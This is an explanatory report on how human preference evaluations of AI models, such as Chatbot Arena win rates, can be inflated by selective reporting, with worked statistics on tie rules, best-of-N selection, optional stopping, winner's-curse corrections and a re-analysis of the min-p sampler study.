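# Protecting human preference evaluations of AI models from cherry-picking, and reporting selection

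## What is a human preference evaluation, and where can results be picked?

A human preference evaluation is a study in which people compare the outputs of two or more AI systems and say which they prefer. Researchers and companies use these studies for work that has no answer key, such as summaries, letters, slide decks or long conversations, because most people can still read two versions and pick one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where anyone can type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote. Similar sites cover code completion, scientific questions and, with *DSArena* (2026), whole data-science reports. The method is also common in research papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers that used human judges to assess longer machine-written texts and found that 22% used pairwise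 comparison.

The headline result is often a single number, which can mislead even if every vote behind it is honest. Someone may have looked at the outputs or votes before deciding what to show, count or publish. Making those decisions in a way that favours a conclusion is cherry-picking, even if the person didn't mean to mislead.

### From prompts to a win rate

The procedure starts with prompts, the questions or tasks that the systems will receive. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write them. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of professional work, experienced practitioners wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Researchers often take prompts from an existing collection.

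Each system then produces an output for each prompt. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run gives a different answer. To account for this, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran each model three times on every prompt in *GDPval*. They had three experts grade each output. The answer also depends on settings such as the instructions that come before the prompt and the tools the model may use.

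People called raters then judge the outputs side by side, normally without seeing the systems' names. Each judgment on one comparison is a vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the platform asks for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to hold so many users to one grading standard. Visitors choose the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and learn the names only afterwards. Votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

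The last step is to count the judgments. The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. The win rate means little unless the study states how ties are counted.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model, A, beats a rival's model, B. It collects 200 prompts, gets one output per prompt from each model, and has one rater vote on each pair. The study's size is ordinary, since the median study in Mei and colleagues' sample used 170 items and three raters. A gets 76 votes, B gets 64, and 60 are ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30 to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were draws, so this many ties would not be unusual.

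A's win rate depends on how ties are counted. It is 53% if a tie counts as half a win, 54% (76 out of 140) if ties are excluded, and 38% if ties stay in the total but don't count as wins. A's developer could also report that A was "at least as good as" B in 68% of votes, while B's developer could truthfully report 62% for B on the same votes.

All of these rules for counting ties have some use. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The best-known figure from *GDPval*, 47.6% for the model Claude Opus 4.1 against human professionals, counts wins plus ties. A reader who mistook it for a half-credit win rate would think the model was closer to the professionals than it was in the votes. A tie also doesn't have to mean that two systems are equally good. Tang and colleagues found that draws were more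 common on very easy prompts, and that closeness in rating hardly predicted them.

### From votes to a rating

With two systems a win rate is enough. With fifty it is unfair, because one system may have met weaker opponents than another. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a positive number for its strength, here s. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

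P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

So if A is twice as strong as B, A's odds of winning are two to one. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) sets out how chess organisations turn strengths into ratings: they take the base-10 logarithm, multiply by 400 and add a constant. Write d for A's rating minus B's. The ratio s(B)/s(A) is then 10^(−d/400), and dividing the top and bottom of the formula by s(A) gives the usual form:

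P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The prediction depends only on the gap between two systems' ratings, so adding 500 points to every system changes nothing. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and neighbours on a leaderboard are much closer than that. The table applies the formula to three gaps and includes pairs of models about that far apart on the list LMSYS published in December 2023.

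| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated system wins | Expected wins in 200 votes without ties | Pair in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 52% | 103 | PPLX-70B-Online over Llama-2-70B-chat (11) |
| 50 points | 57% | 114 | GPT-4-0314 over GPT-4-0613 (49) |
| 100 points | 64% | 128 | GPT-4-Turbo over Claude-2.1 (99) |

An 11-point lead is thus worth three votes in 200 above an even split. Model A's 53% corresponds to about 21 points.

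A computer calculates ratings from real votes by searching for the set that makes those votes most probable. This method assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C at six to one, or 86% of the time, even if no rater compared A and C. The method also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of what raters would say. It does not correct for votes, opponents or whole systems that someone removed because of their results.

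### Eight places to pick

In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the developer of model A could let the results, or a glimpse of them, influence the study at eight points.

1. Outputs. The developer generates five answers from A for each prompt, shows raters the best one, and gives B a single try. This is best-of-N selection: try N candidates and keep the one that scores highest. It is fair enough when the product itself works that way. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a set-up in which GPT-5 produced four candidates and a GPT-5 judge chose among them, and they said so. It misleads when customers will get the first answer and raters saw the best of five.

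2. Prompts. Having noticed that A writes good travel plans and poor proofs, the developer fills the set with travel plans. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), on a widely used collection of test datasets, contains a demonstration of how far this can go: by choosing which twenty datasets to report, its authors made a vacuous idea look very good. They also point out that when a paper reports an unexplained subset, a reader cannot tell whether its authors picked it for the results.

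3. Rival systems and their settings. The developer also tried A against models C and D, lost to both, and reports only B. Or it spends weeks on A's instructions and leaves B on the defaults. That second choice can matter a good deal, since in *GDPval* a more careful prompt alone raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points.

4. Variants of one's own model. The developer has ten versions of A, puts each through the 200 prompts and publishes the highest score as the score of "A". Some of that score is luck, so on average it overstates how good the chosen version is. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented the practice on Chatbot Arena.

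5. Raters and exclusions. Suppose twenty raters cast ten votes each. Two of them voted suspiciously fast and mostly for B, with 12 votes for B, 4 for A and 4 ties. Without those two, A's win rate rises from 53% to nearly 56%. Large samples do not always protect against this. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena and found that removing 0.003% of all votes could change which model came first. That is a worst case, and careless deletion would rarely hit on those votes, but it shows how little separates the top models.

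6. Outcome measures. The raters also judged accuracy and tone; A lost on accuracy, so the announcement is about tone. The tie rules belong here as well, and so does the choice between a relative and an absolute measure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A developer who compared this year's "both are bad" rate with last year's could therefore report a decline, or hide an improvement, with no error in the data.

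7. Stopping time. After 120 votes A stands at 57%. The developer had planned on 200, but the result looks clear, so it stops. If A had stood at 49%, it would have carried on. This is optional stopping.

8. Whole studies. The developer ran the same comparison in spring, lost, and put the result in a drawer. The autumn study, which it won, is the one that anybody reads about.

The last of these is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because a careful reader of the autumn study will find nothing wrong with it.

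### Picking without meaning to

Some of these examples are plainly sneaky, but most real cases probably look more like this one. The developer has its 76 votes for A, 64 for B and 60 ties, and an analyst goes through them before writing up. Forty of the prompts are trivial, such as "hi", "test" and "tell me a joke". On those, B won 20 times and A won 8. The analyst leaves them out because people don't buy a model for its replies to such prompts, and says so in the write-up. A's win rate on the other 160 prompts is 57.5%.

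A p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if raters had no preference between the two models. With ties set aside, it falls from about 0.35 on the full set, which is no real evidence of a preference, to about 0.03 on the smaller set, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The 0.03 is wrong because its calculation assumes the study had only one way to reach a good result, when it had two. Excluding the trivial prompts and keeping them are both defensible, and the analyst ran only one test on the reduced set, but the choice depended on the votes. If the trivial prompts had favoured A, they would probably have stayed in as "everyday use".

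Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways to arrive at a test:

- There is only one possible analysis, and the researcher runs it.
- Several analyses are possible, and the researcher commits to one before seeing the data.
- The researcher runs a single analysis but picks it after seeing the data, and would have picked another had the data come out differently.
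- The researcher runs many analyses and reports the best. This is "fishing".

They think the trouble in published work comes mostly from single analyses chosen after seeing the data. Researchers who hear this criticism take it as an accusation of fishing and answer, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. That does not show that they chose it beforehand. Two acceptable options at each of the eight points above make 256 possible studies, and a team that runs one may never notice the other 255.

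Gelman and Loken admit that it sounds odd to fault people for analyses they never ran, but they reply that a p-value is itself a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who uses one has already agreed to answer for those analyses. Gelman (2016) adds that even a full list of the analyses performed is not enough, because a valid p-value depends on what the researchers would have done with different data. Gelman and Loken also concede that the forks hardly matter when real differences are large, samples are big and there is little noise. If A had won 170 of the 200 votes, no sensible treatment of forty trivial prompts could have changed the verdict. But leading AI models are often only a few dozen rating points apart, and forks matter most when the gap is that small.

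This report uses "cherry-picking" for honest selection as well as dishonest selection. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (Gelman, 2018) gives two reasons against treating the subject as one of misconduct. Critics end up implying bad intent where there was only a poor method, and researchers who know they are not cheating, like the analyst who dropped the "hi" prompts, conclude that their work is fine. Intent matters for assigning blame and for guessing whether someone will find a way round a rule, but it doesn't change how far off the published number is.

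*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Gavin Leech and colleagues, 2024) describes more than forty practices that fall short of outright fraud, most of them from the testing of language models on public benchmarks. It sorts them into contamination, where test material leaks into training, cherry-picking, and misreporting. Several match one of the eight points. For instance, "baseline nerfing" means giving the rival system less care than one's own, and reporting the luckiest of several training runs is a form of picking among variants. Benchmarks with an answer key leave less room at the fifth point, though, because it is harder for a developer to justify dropping an inconvenient correct answer than an inconvenient rater.

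## How much can selection alone inflate a result?

Suppose models A and B are equally good, so every vote between them is a coin toss. A study of 200 votes will still rarely end at exactly 50%. Someone who picks among such results is picking among chance deviations from 50%, so it helps to know how large those deviations are.

### Luck in a single study

The standard error is the typical distance between a study's result and the result that an endless supply of votes would give. For a win rate p from n independent votes:

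standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. About two studies in three will give a result within one standard error of the true value, here between 46.5% and 53.5%, and about 19 in 20 will give one within 1.96 standard errors, between 43% and 57%. A score of 53% is therefore ordinary for a model that is no better than its rival.

Counting ties as half a win makes the standard error a little smaller (3.0 points if 30% of votes are ties). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume from here on that every vote has a winner. Votes that are not independent make the standard error larger. If one rater casts ten votes and always prefers the longer answer, those ten votes provide little more information than one.

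### The best of ten

Now the developer runs the same study ten times and publishes the highest score. The ten scores still average about 50%, but the highest of N scores should exceed the true value by c_N standard errors, where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For ten draws, c_N is 1.54, so the developer can expect to publish a score that is 1.54 × 3.5 = 5.4 points too high, or 55.4% for a model with no advantage.

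| Studies run (N) | c_N | Expected best score, 200 votes each | Same score as a rating lead | Expected best score, 800 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.0% | 14 points | 51.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 54.1% | 29 points | 52.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 55.4% | 38 points | 52.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 56.6% | 46 points | 53.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 58.9% | 62 points | 54.4% |

Inflation grows fastest over the first few studies. Going from one study to five adds 4.1 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 2.3. Collecting four times as many votes per study halves the inflation.

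Significance tests have the same weakness. Suppose raters judge accuracy, tone and overall quality on four kinds of prompt, which makes twelve comparisons. If the models are equal, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. With twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. A developer who reports only the results that favour A has a 26% chance of finding at least one. Tests that use the same raters would not be independent, since a rater who likes A's tone will often like A overall. That overlap usually lowers the 46%, though never below 5%.

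### True gain and bias

Ten versions of a model are seldom identical. Let their true win rates against B vary around some average with standard deviation τ, and let σ be the standard error of each measurement. If both follow bell curves, the measured scores spread out more than the true ones, with standard deviation √(τ² + σ²). The winner's measured score should therefore exceed the average variant by:

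c_N · √(τ² + σ²)

Part of that lead is real. A variant with a high score is probably better than average and probably also lucky, and on average the real share of its lead is τ² / (τ² + σ²), the share of the total variance that comes from true differences. Multiplying the lead by that share splits it in two:

true advantage = c_N · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

bias = c_N · σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Ten variants might have true win rates against B that average 50%, with a standard deviation of τ = 3 points, and be measured with an error of σ = 3.5 points. Their measured scores would then have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The winner should score about 57.1%, but its true win rate should be about 53.0%, so selection bias accounts for about 4.1 points of its 7.1-point lead. Singh and colleagues and the operators of Chatbot Arena disagree about how large selection bias was on that site.

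*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this split for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score best. Hu and Tang note that it is the "breeder's equation" of genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Their version also includes an error shared by all the candidates. If B happened to answer these 200 prompts poorly, all ten variants of A look good. This error doesn't affect which variant wins, and it averages out over many studies, but within one study it shifts every score together, so comparing the variants can't reveal it.

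Choosing the top scorer still benefits customers. A developer who picked a variant at random would get 50% on average, and one who picks the top scorer gets 53.0%. But quoting 57.1%, the score used to make the choice, overstates what customers receive.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate choosing an option from estimating its value in business experiments. They call the loss from deploying something other than the best option "regret". In their simulations, simply picking the top scorer was a good way to keep regret low, but its raw score was often a poor estimate of its value. In the example, someone who knew the true win rates could have picked a variant at about 54.6%, so the expected regret is 1.6 points, while the bias in the winner's score is 4.1 points. Increasing the votes per variant from 200 to 800 reduces the bias to 1.4 points and raises the winner's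 true advantage from 3.0 points to 4.0.

A developer who publishes only wins can inflate a result with a single variant, even if every study is run honestly. Hu and Tang work out the case of one candidate that is truly one standard error worse than what it would replace. In vote terms, A's true win rate against B is 46.5%, and the developer publishes only if A scores above 50%. That happens about one time in six, and the published scores average 51.8%, so A appears to beat B although it loses more often than not.

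### How large the inflation is in practice

The formulas assume that scores follow a bell curve with a known spread, but real scores don't meet those conditions. Two studies from late 2026 measured the inflation directly. Both used tasks scored automatically or by AI judges, where it is easy to score a winner again, but selection inflates results from human votes in the same way.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) split the tasks in each of 14 AI benchmarks into random halves, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The top model's scores on the two halves differed by 2.4 points on average. For the full benchmarks, which have twice as many tasks as the halves, they estimate that the top score is too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest estimate is for a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models,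 19 of which were too close to separate, and the smallest is for one with 988 tasks.

Those amounts matter because top scores rise in small steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the scores of the two tied leaders are overstated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. The estimates cover only luck in which tasks a benchmark contains. A company that privately tried several versions and chose one to submit would add further bias.

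Repeated selection on the same small test inflates a result far more. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their instructions for up to 20 rounds, scored each rewrite on the same items, and then tested the final version on 600 items the loop had not used. In a pre-registered study, the loop's final score was too high by 13 to 20 points when it used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. They also examined GEPA, a program that improves instructions automatically. With 16 items, it measured a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' questions, but the real gain was 1.2. The 18.8-point gain comes from the scores GEPA uses to choose between instructions, whereas the gains its developers published came from separate test sets. A team that compares each new version of a chatbot on the same 16 favourite prompts runs the same risk of inflation.

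### Why small studies exaggerate most

A study's power is the chance that it will detect a true difference of a given size. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies the standard calculation to preference votes. Let δ be the distance between the true win rate and 50%, written as a fraction. For a 90% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a study needs about

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

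votes with a winner. The constant comes from (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4, where 1.96 belongs to the 5% level and 1.28 to the 90% power. A true win rate of 60% needs about 260 votes, 55% needs about 1,050, and 53% needs about 2,900. In the original study A had 76 of the 140 votes that weren't ties, or 54.3%. If that were its true win rate, the developer would have needed about 1,430 such votes to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

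Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 votes with a winner. In six of them the split was within 10 points of even, and a typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes to detect a difference. Lee concludes that a finding of no significant difference is usually due to too few votes and is not evidence that the models are equal. These figures are a best case because they assume the votes are independent. If all the votes in a study shared even a correlation of 0.001, no number of them would give 90% power to detect a true win rate of 55%, because the shared error never averages out. Lee found almost no extra correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt, but few votes shared a prompt, so this is weak evidence.

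Low power would merely waste money if people published everything. When they publish only significant wins, it also inflates the results. Suppose A's true win rate is 53%:

| Votes | Lowest significant win rate | Chance of a significant win for A | Average score among those wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.9% | 6% | 67% |
| 200 | 56.9% | 13% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 52.2% | 77% | 53.4% |

If the real lead is 3 points, a study with 50 votes has to overshoot it by more than 10 points to reach significance. A reader who sees only the significant wins sees a lead of 17 points on average. Picking the best of several variants also inflates the result. If the developer tests ten variants with 50 votes each and τ is still 3, the winner should show a win rate of about 61.8%, but its true win rate should be about 51.8%.

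Choosing prompts carefully can make each vote more informative. Lee compares Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks, and reports that for the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena. Lee concludes that curated prompts produce larger margins and so require fewer votes. The evidence for this is thin, though it makes sense that a prompt like "hi" reveals little about which model is better. Arena had one vote per prompt, so its variance also includes ordinary disagreement between raters, which Lee could separate out on MT-Bench because it had several votes per prompt. The median margin was also smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points over 15 pairs) than on Arena (32.1 points over 34 pairs), although the pairs were not the same. Lee warns that a margin found on curated prompts may not carry over to open-ended use, so a developer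 who uses MT-Bench results to plan an Arena-style study will probably collect too few votes.

Lee also suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before choosing the size of the main study. In the worked example, a 56% win rate in 50 pilot votes leads to a planned study of 731 votes. But with 50 votes the standard error of the win rate is 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 62%. A developer who goes ahead only after an encouraging pilot will tend to overestimate the margin and plan too small a study.

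### Looking at the votes as they come in

Optional stopping gives a developer many chances to find a significant difference between two equal models in a single study. If the developer tests after every 20 votes, a 200-vote study contains ten tests, and only one of them has to be significant.

Medical researchers worked out the consequences in the 1970s, since doctors running a trial have good reasons to look early. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, lists the chance of at least one false success when each look uses the ordinary 5% level:

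| Number of looks | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With enough time and money, a developer is certain to get a significant difference between two identical models. Pocock remarked that this leaves "the unscrupulous investigator ample scope", but an investigator who is merely impatient has much the same scope.

In a group-sequential design, the researcher fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a significance level below 5% at each look, so that the overall chance of a false success stays at 5%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with the first version that ordinary doctors could use, a two-page note with two small tables. The level at each look is 1.58% for five looks and about 1% for ten.

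Pocock applied the five-look rule to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look, the p-value was below the ordinary threshold of 0.05 but above the rule's threshold of 0.0158, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". In the 200-vote study, with a look after every 40 votes, the same rule would require A to have about 61% of the first 120 votes for a significant result. In the earlier example, the developer stopped after 120 votes with A at 57%, which isn't significant even by the ordinary test (the p-value is about 0.14).

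Pocock's rule uses the same p-value threshold at every look. The main alternative, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is very strict early and close to an ordinary test at the end. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives a formula under which the threshold at the first of five looks, in standard errors, is 2.2 times the threshold at the last. This rule requires only a slightly larger maximum sample. For online experiments with one early look, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* gives a maximum of 502 to 519 instead of 500.

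An anytime-valid test lets evaluators check the results whenever they like, without fixing the number of looks in advance. One such test works as a bet. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and, before each vote, bets a tenth of the current stake on A at even odds. A vote for A multiplies the stake by 1.1, and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.9. If the models are equal, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore watch every vote and declare A the winner if the stake reaches 20. After 120 votes with 68 for A, the stake is only 2.7. If A kept winning 57% of votes, reaching 20 would take roughly 330 votes in total.

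A confidence sequence does the same job for estimates. It gives a range for A's win rate after every vote, and with 95% probability the true value lies inside all of the ranges at once. An experimenter using one "may stop at any time according to any rule" (*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, 2018). *Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought the idea to website experiments, where managers watch results on a dashboard all day. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applied it to human votes on language models. Its procedure runs one bet on each model and can use the votes so far to choose the next prompt.

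The freedom to check results at any time requires more votes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated school trials in which the results were checked 100 times. When there was no real effect, unadjusted testing found one 37.6% of the time, very close to Pocock's figure, while the anytime-valid tests did so about 2% of the time. When there was a real effect, an anytime-valid test had found it in 48% of trials by 400 pupils per group. An ordinary test planned for that size would have found it in about 81%. An evaluator who can commit to a number of votes therefore has a better chance of detecting a real difference by doing so, and can write the commitment into the study's plan. Even more votes are needed if the ranges have to hold for each kind of prompt separately. Hait (2026) calculates in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that an overall range assembled from four equally common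 kinds is at least twice as wide as one from the pooled votes.

### Correcting the winner's score

Choosing among variants needs its own correction, even when the stopping rule is sound. Hu and Tang point out that an anytime-valid test's guarantee holds for one fixed candidate, and that choosing the best of several candidates before the test voids it.

The simplest correction is the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with twelve tests each has to be significant at the 0.42% level. On 200 votes, this raises the lowest significant win rate from 56.9% to 60.1%. The method keeps the chance of any false success to at most 5%, even if the tests overlap. But the developer has to count the tests honestly, and by Gelman and Loken's argument the count should include tests that the developer would have run if the votes had come out differently. The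 method also doesn't correct the win rate itself, so if a variant passes with 61%, that figure is probably still somewhat inflated by luck.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals for an option chosen because of its score. Its conditional method takes as given that the variant won and finds the true win rates that would make its score unsurprising. If the runner-up scored 56.9%, the winner had to score at least that much to win, so its 57.1% is weak evidence that its true win rate is above 50%. Almost no correction is necessary if the runner-up scored 50%. For independent variants, *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple rule that the winner is significant at the 5% level only if its p-value is less than a twentieth of the runner-up's. In the example with ten variants, the runner-up should score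 about 54.6%, which has a one-sided p-value of about 0.1. The winner would then need a p-value below about 0.005, but its 57.1% gives about 0.02, so it is not significant.

The conditional intervals can be very wide when the top models score almost the same. Andrews and colleagues offer a hybrid method that limits the width, though in Berman and colleagues' simulations its intervals were still wider than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) aims to give the ordinary interval when the winner is clearly ahead. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the choice of winner slightly random, which leaves more information in the data for estimating the winner's quality.

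Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Inference for Losers* that low-ranked entries in a league table tend to look worse than they are. A developer that compares its best variant with the lowest-scoring rival therefore benefits twice from luck, which tends to raise its own score and lower the rival's.

Shrinkage corrects the winner's lead over the average variant by multiplying it by the share that is likely to be real. Here that share is 9 / 21.25 = 42%, which reduces the lead from 7.1 points to 3.0. A developer who doesn't know τ can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the ten measured scores, then divide by that variance to get the share. But ten scores give only a rough estimate of the variance. In the example, the estimate of τ² should be about 9, with a typical error of about 10, so the calculated share could be anywhere from zero to well over half. Hu and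 Tang found the same pattern over many selections on 16 items. Shrinkage brought the winners' average lead to within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points without it, but the estimate from any single run was imprecise. An outsider can't do the calculation if the developer published only the winner's score.

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by resampling the benchmark. They draw a smaller set of tasks at random, allowing repeats, find the top-scoring model on that set, and record how far its score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and scale it down to account for the full benchmark's larger size. In the split-half test, subtracting this estimate cut the error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The method requires every model's result on every task, and they warn that it may overcorrect when the true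 differences between models are about as large as the noise.

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections and found that none was best in every case. When the options differed a lot, the raw score was fine. When they were nearly equal, cross-fitting did best. This method chooses a winner on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Comparisons between leading AI models attract the most attention, but these models tend to be close together, so the raw score is least reliable for them.

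### Fresh votes

The correction that needs the fewest assumptions is to measure the winner again. The developer chooses a variant based on the first 200 votes, collects 200 new votes for it alone, and reports only the new ones. On average, the win rate in the new votes will equal the variant's true win rate, 53.0% in the example, regardless of τ or the number of variants. If ten variants each received 200 votes at first, this adds 10% to the total number of votes needed.

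Fresh votes remove the bias but not the noise. The new score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a result of 53.0% has a range of about 46% to 60%, and the developer can't say that A beats B. In Hu and Tang's test with 64 fresh items, the average bias also disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but that was still as large as a typical gain. Because only one variant needs fresh votes, the developer can collect many more of them. With 2,000 votes, the standard error is 1.1 points.

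The prompts and outputs should be new too. The winner may have scored well partly because the 200 prompts happened to suit it, or because a few of its answers happened to be unusually good. Having new raters judge the same answers removes only the luck that came from the old raters.

It is tempting to add the old votes to the fresh ones, since the developer has already paid for them. Pooling keeps the bias and dilutes it:

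bias after pooling = original bias × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

Pooling 200 old votes with 200 fresh ones leaves half of the 4.1-point inflation, and the pooled score should be about 55.0%. With 800 fresh votes, a fifth remains, or 0.8 points. Adding more fresh votes shrinks the inflation further but never removes it entirely. The pooled score also looks more precise than the fresh one because it uses more votes, and the larger sample combined with the remaining bias can make a result statistically significant.

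In the example with 200 votes of each kind, the pooled score is usually a little closer to the truth than the fresh score, with a typical error of about 3.0 points rather than 3.5. A developer deciding privately what to ship might reasonably use it. But the pooled score tends to overstate A's performance, while the fresh score is as likely to be too low as too high. A reader comparing A with a rival's model can't correct for the pooled score's bias without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

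Fresh votes also stop protecting against selection once the developer uses them to choose which result to publish. This happens if the developer dislikes the 53%, collects another 200 votes on the runner-up and publishes the better of the two results.

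## What have checks of published human evaluations found?

One of the best-documented disputes over a published human evaluation concerns min-p, a method for picking words from a language model's predictions. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) argued, based partly on a study with human raters, that min-p produces better and more varied text than the usual methods. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its 2025 oral presentations, which go to about 1% of submissions. Nguyen and colleagues had put their raw data online, so other researchers could examine the scores.

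### What min-p does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a procedure called a sampler picks one. Basic sampling draws from the whole list. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, so the text becomes more varied and, if the temperature is high enough, incoherent.

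One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples is a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98% at temperature 1 but only 34% at temperature 3. Two of the samplers in the dispute cut off the unlikely tokens:

- Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. At temperature 3 it still allows "a" and "moisture" in the example.
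- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a certain fraction as likely as the top one. In the example only "light" and "sunlight" remain.

So there is good reason to expect min-p to work better at high temperatures, but whether people prefer its stories, and at which temperatures, is a separate question.

### The first human study

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a single prompt, "Write me a creative story?" They used three samplers (basic, top-p and min-p), three temperatures (1, 2 and 3) and two diversity settings. For top-p, p was 0.1 in the low setting and 0.9 in the high setting. For min-p, the fraction was 0.2 in the low setting and 0.05 in the high setting.

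For each of the six combinations of temperature and diversity settings, raters read three short stories from each sampler. They scored each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity (how different the stories felt). The samplers appeared only as Model A, B and C. At the end, raters wrote which model they liked most.

The researchers recruited 70 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and excluded 16 who failed attention checks. If the remaining 54 answered every question, they gave 1,944 scores.

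The paper's table of results had only min-p and top-p in it. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that min-p had "consistently scored higher" than top-p in all settings, and that a paired t-test confirmed the difference at the 5% level. (A paired t-test checks whether the average gap between two scores from the same raters is larger than chance would explain.)

### What the re-analysis found

The re-analysis began with a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. According to Schaeffer (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the student came to think he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to present. Schaeffer and co-authors then looked at the posted data and found about 648 scores for basic sampling, a third of the data, that the min-p researchers had collected but left out of their paper.

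They also asked how the t-test worked. The first author explained publicly that the team had pooled quality and diversity scores from all temperatures and both diversity settings into one test. Min-p's published average was higher than top-p's in all twelve comparisons, so the sentence about all settings is true of the averages. But its lead averaged 3.2 points at the low diversity setting and less than 0.4 points at the high one, so about 90% of the pooled lead comes from the low setting.

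At that setting, top-p had almost no choice of tokens. With p = 0.1, it stops adding tokens once their combined probability reaches 10%, and in the rainbow example "light" alone exceeds that, even at temperature 3. Three stories written this way will be nearly identical, and raters gave them about 2 out of 10 for diversity. The first author told the critics to focus on the high setting because the low ones were "quite experimental".

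Schaeffer and co-authors did so, and ran twelve tests comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on both measures at all three temperatures. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) reports that five of the tests favoured min-p at the 5% level, and one still did after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

A claim about every setting needs a different check, because even the weakest of the twelve results should be significant. Schaeffer reports a p-value of 0.378 for that result, so the claim fails even without any correction.

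The data undermine the claim that min-p is consistently better than the other samplers, but it may still be better sometimes. Five of the twelve tests favored min-p, well above the 0.6 expected on average if the samplers were equal, although the tests are not independent because they share raters and stories. The critics also chose, after the data were public, to leave out the low diversity setting. They had a good reason, but including it would have helped min-p against top-p.

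Both sides' tests are also limited because all 54 raters read the same stories, three per sampler in each combination, from one prompt. If min-p happened to produce a dull story, every rater saw it. More raters would make the scores for those stories more precise, but the tests can't show how the samplers would do on other stories or prompts.

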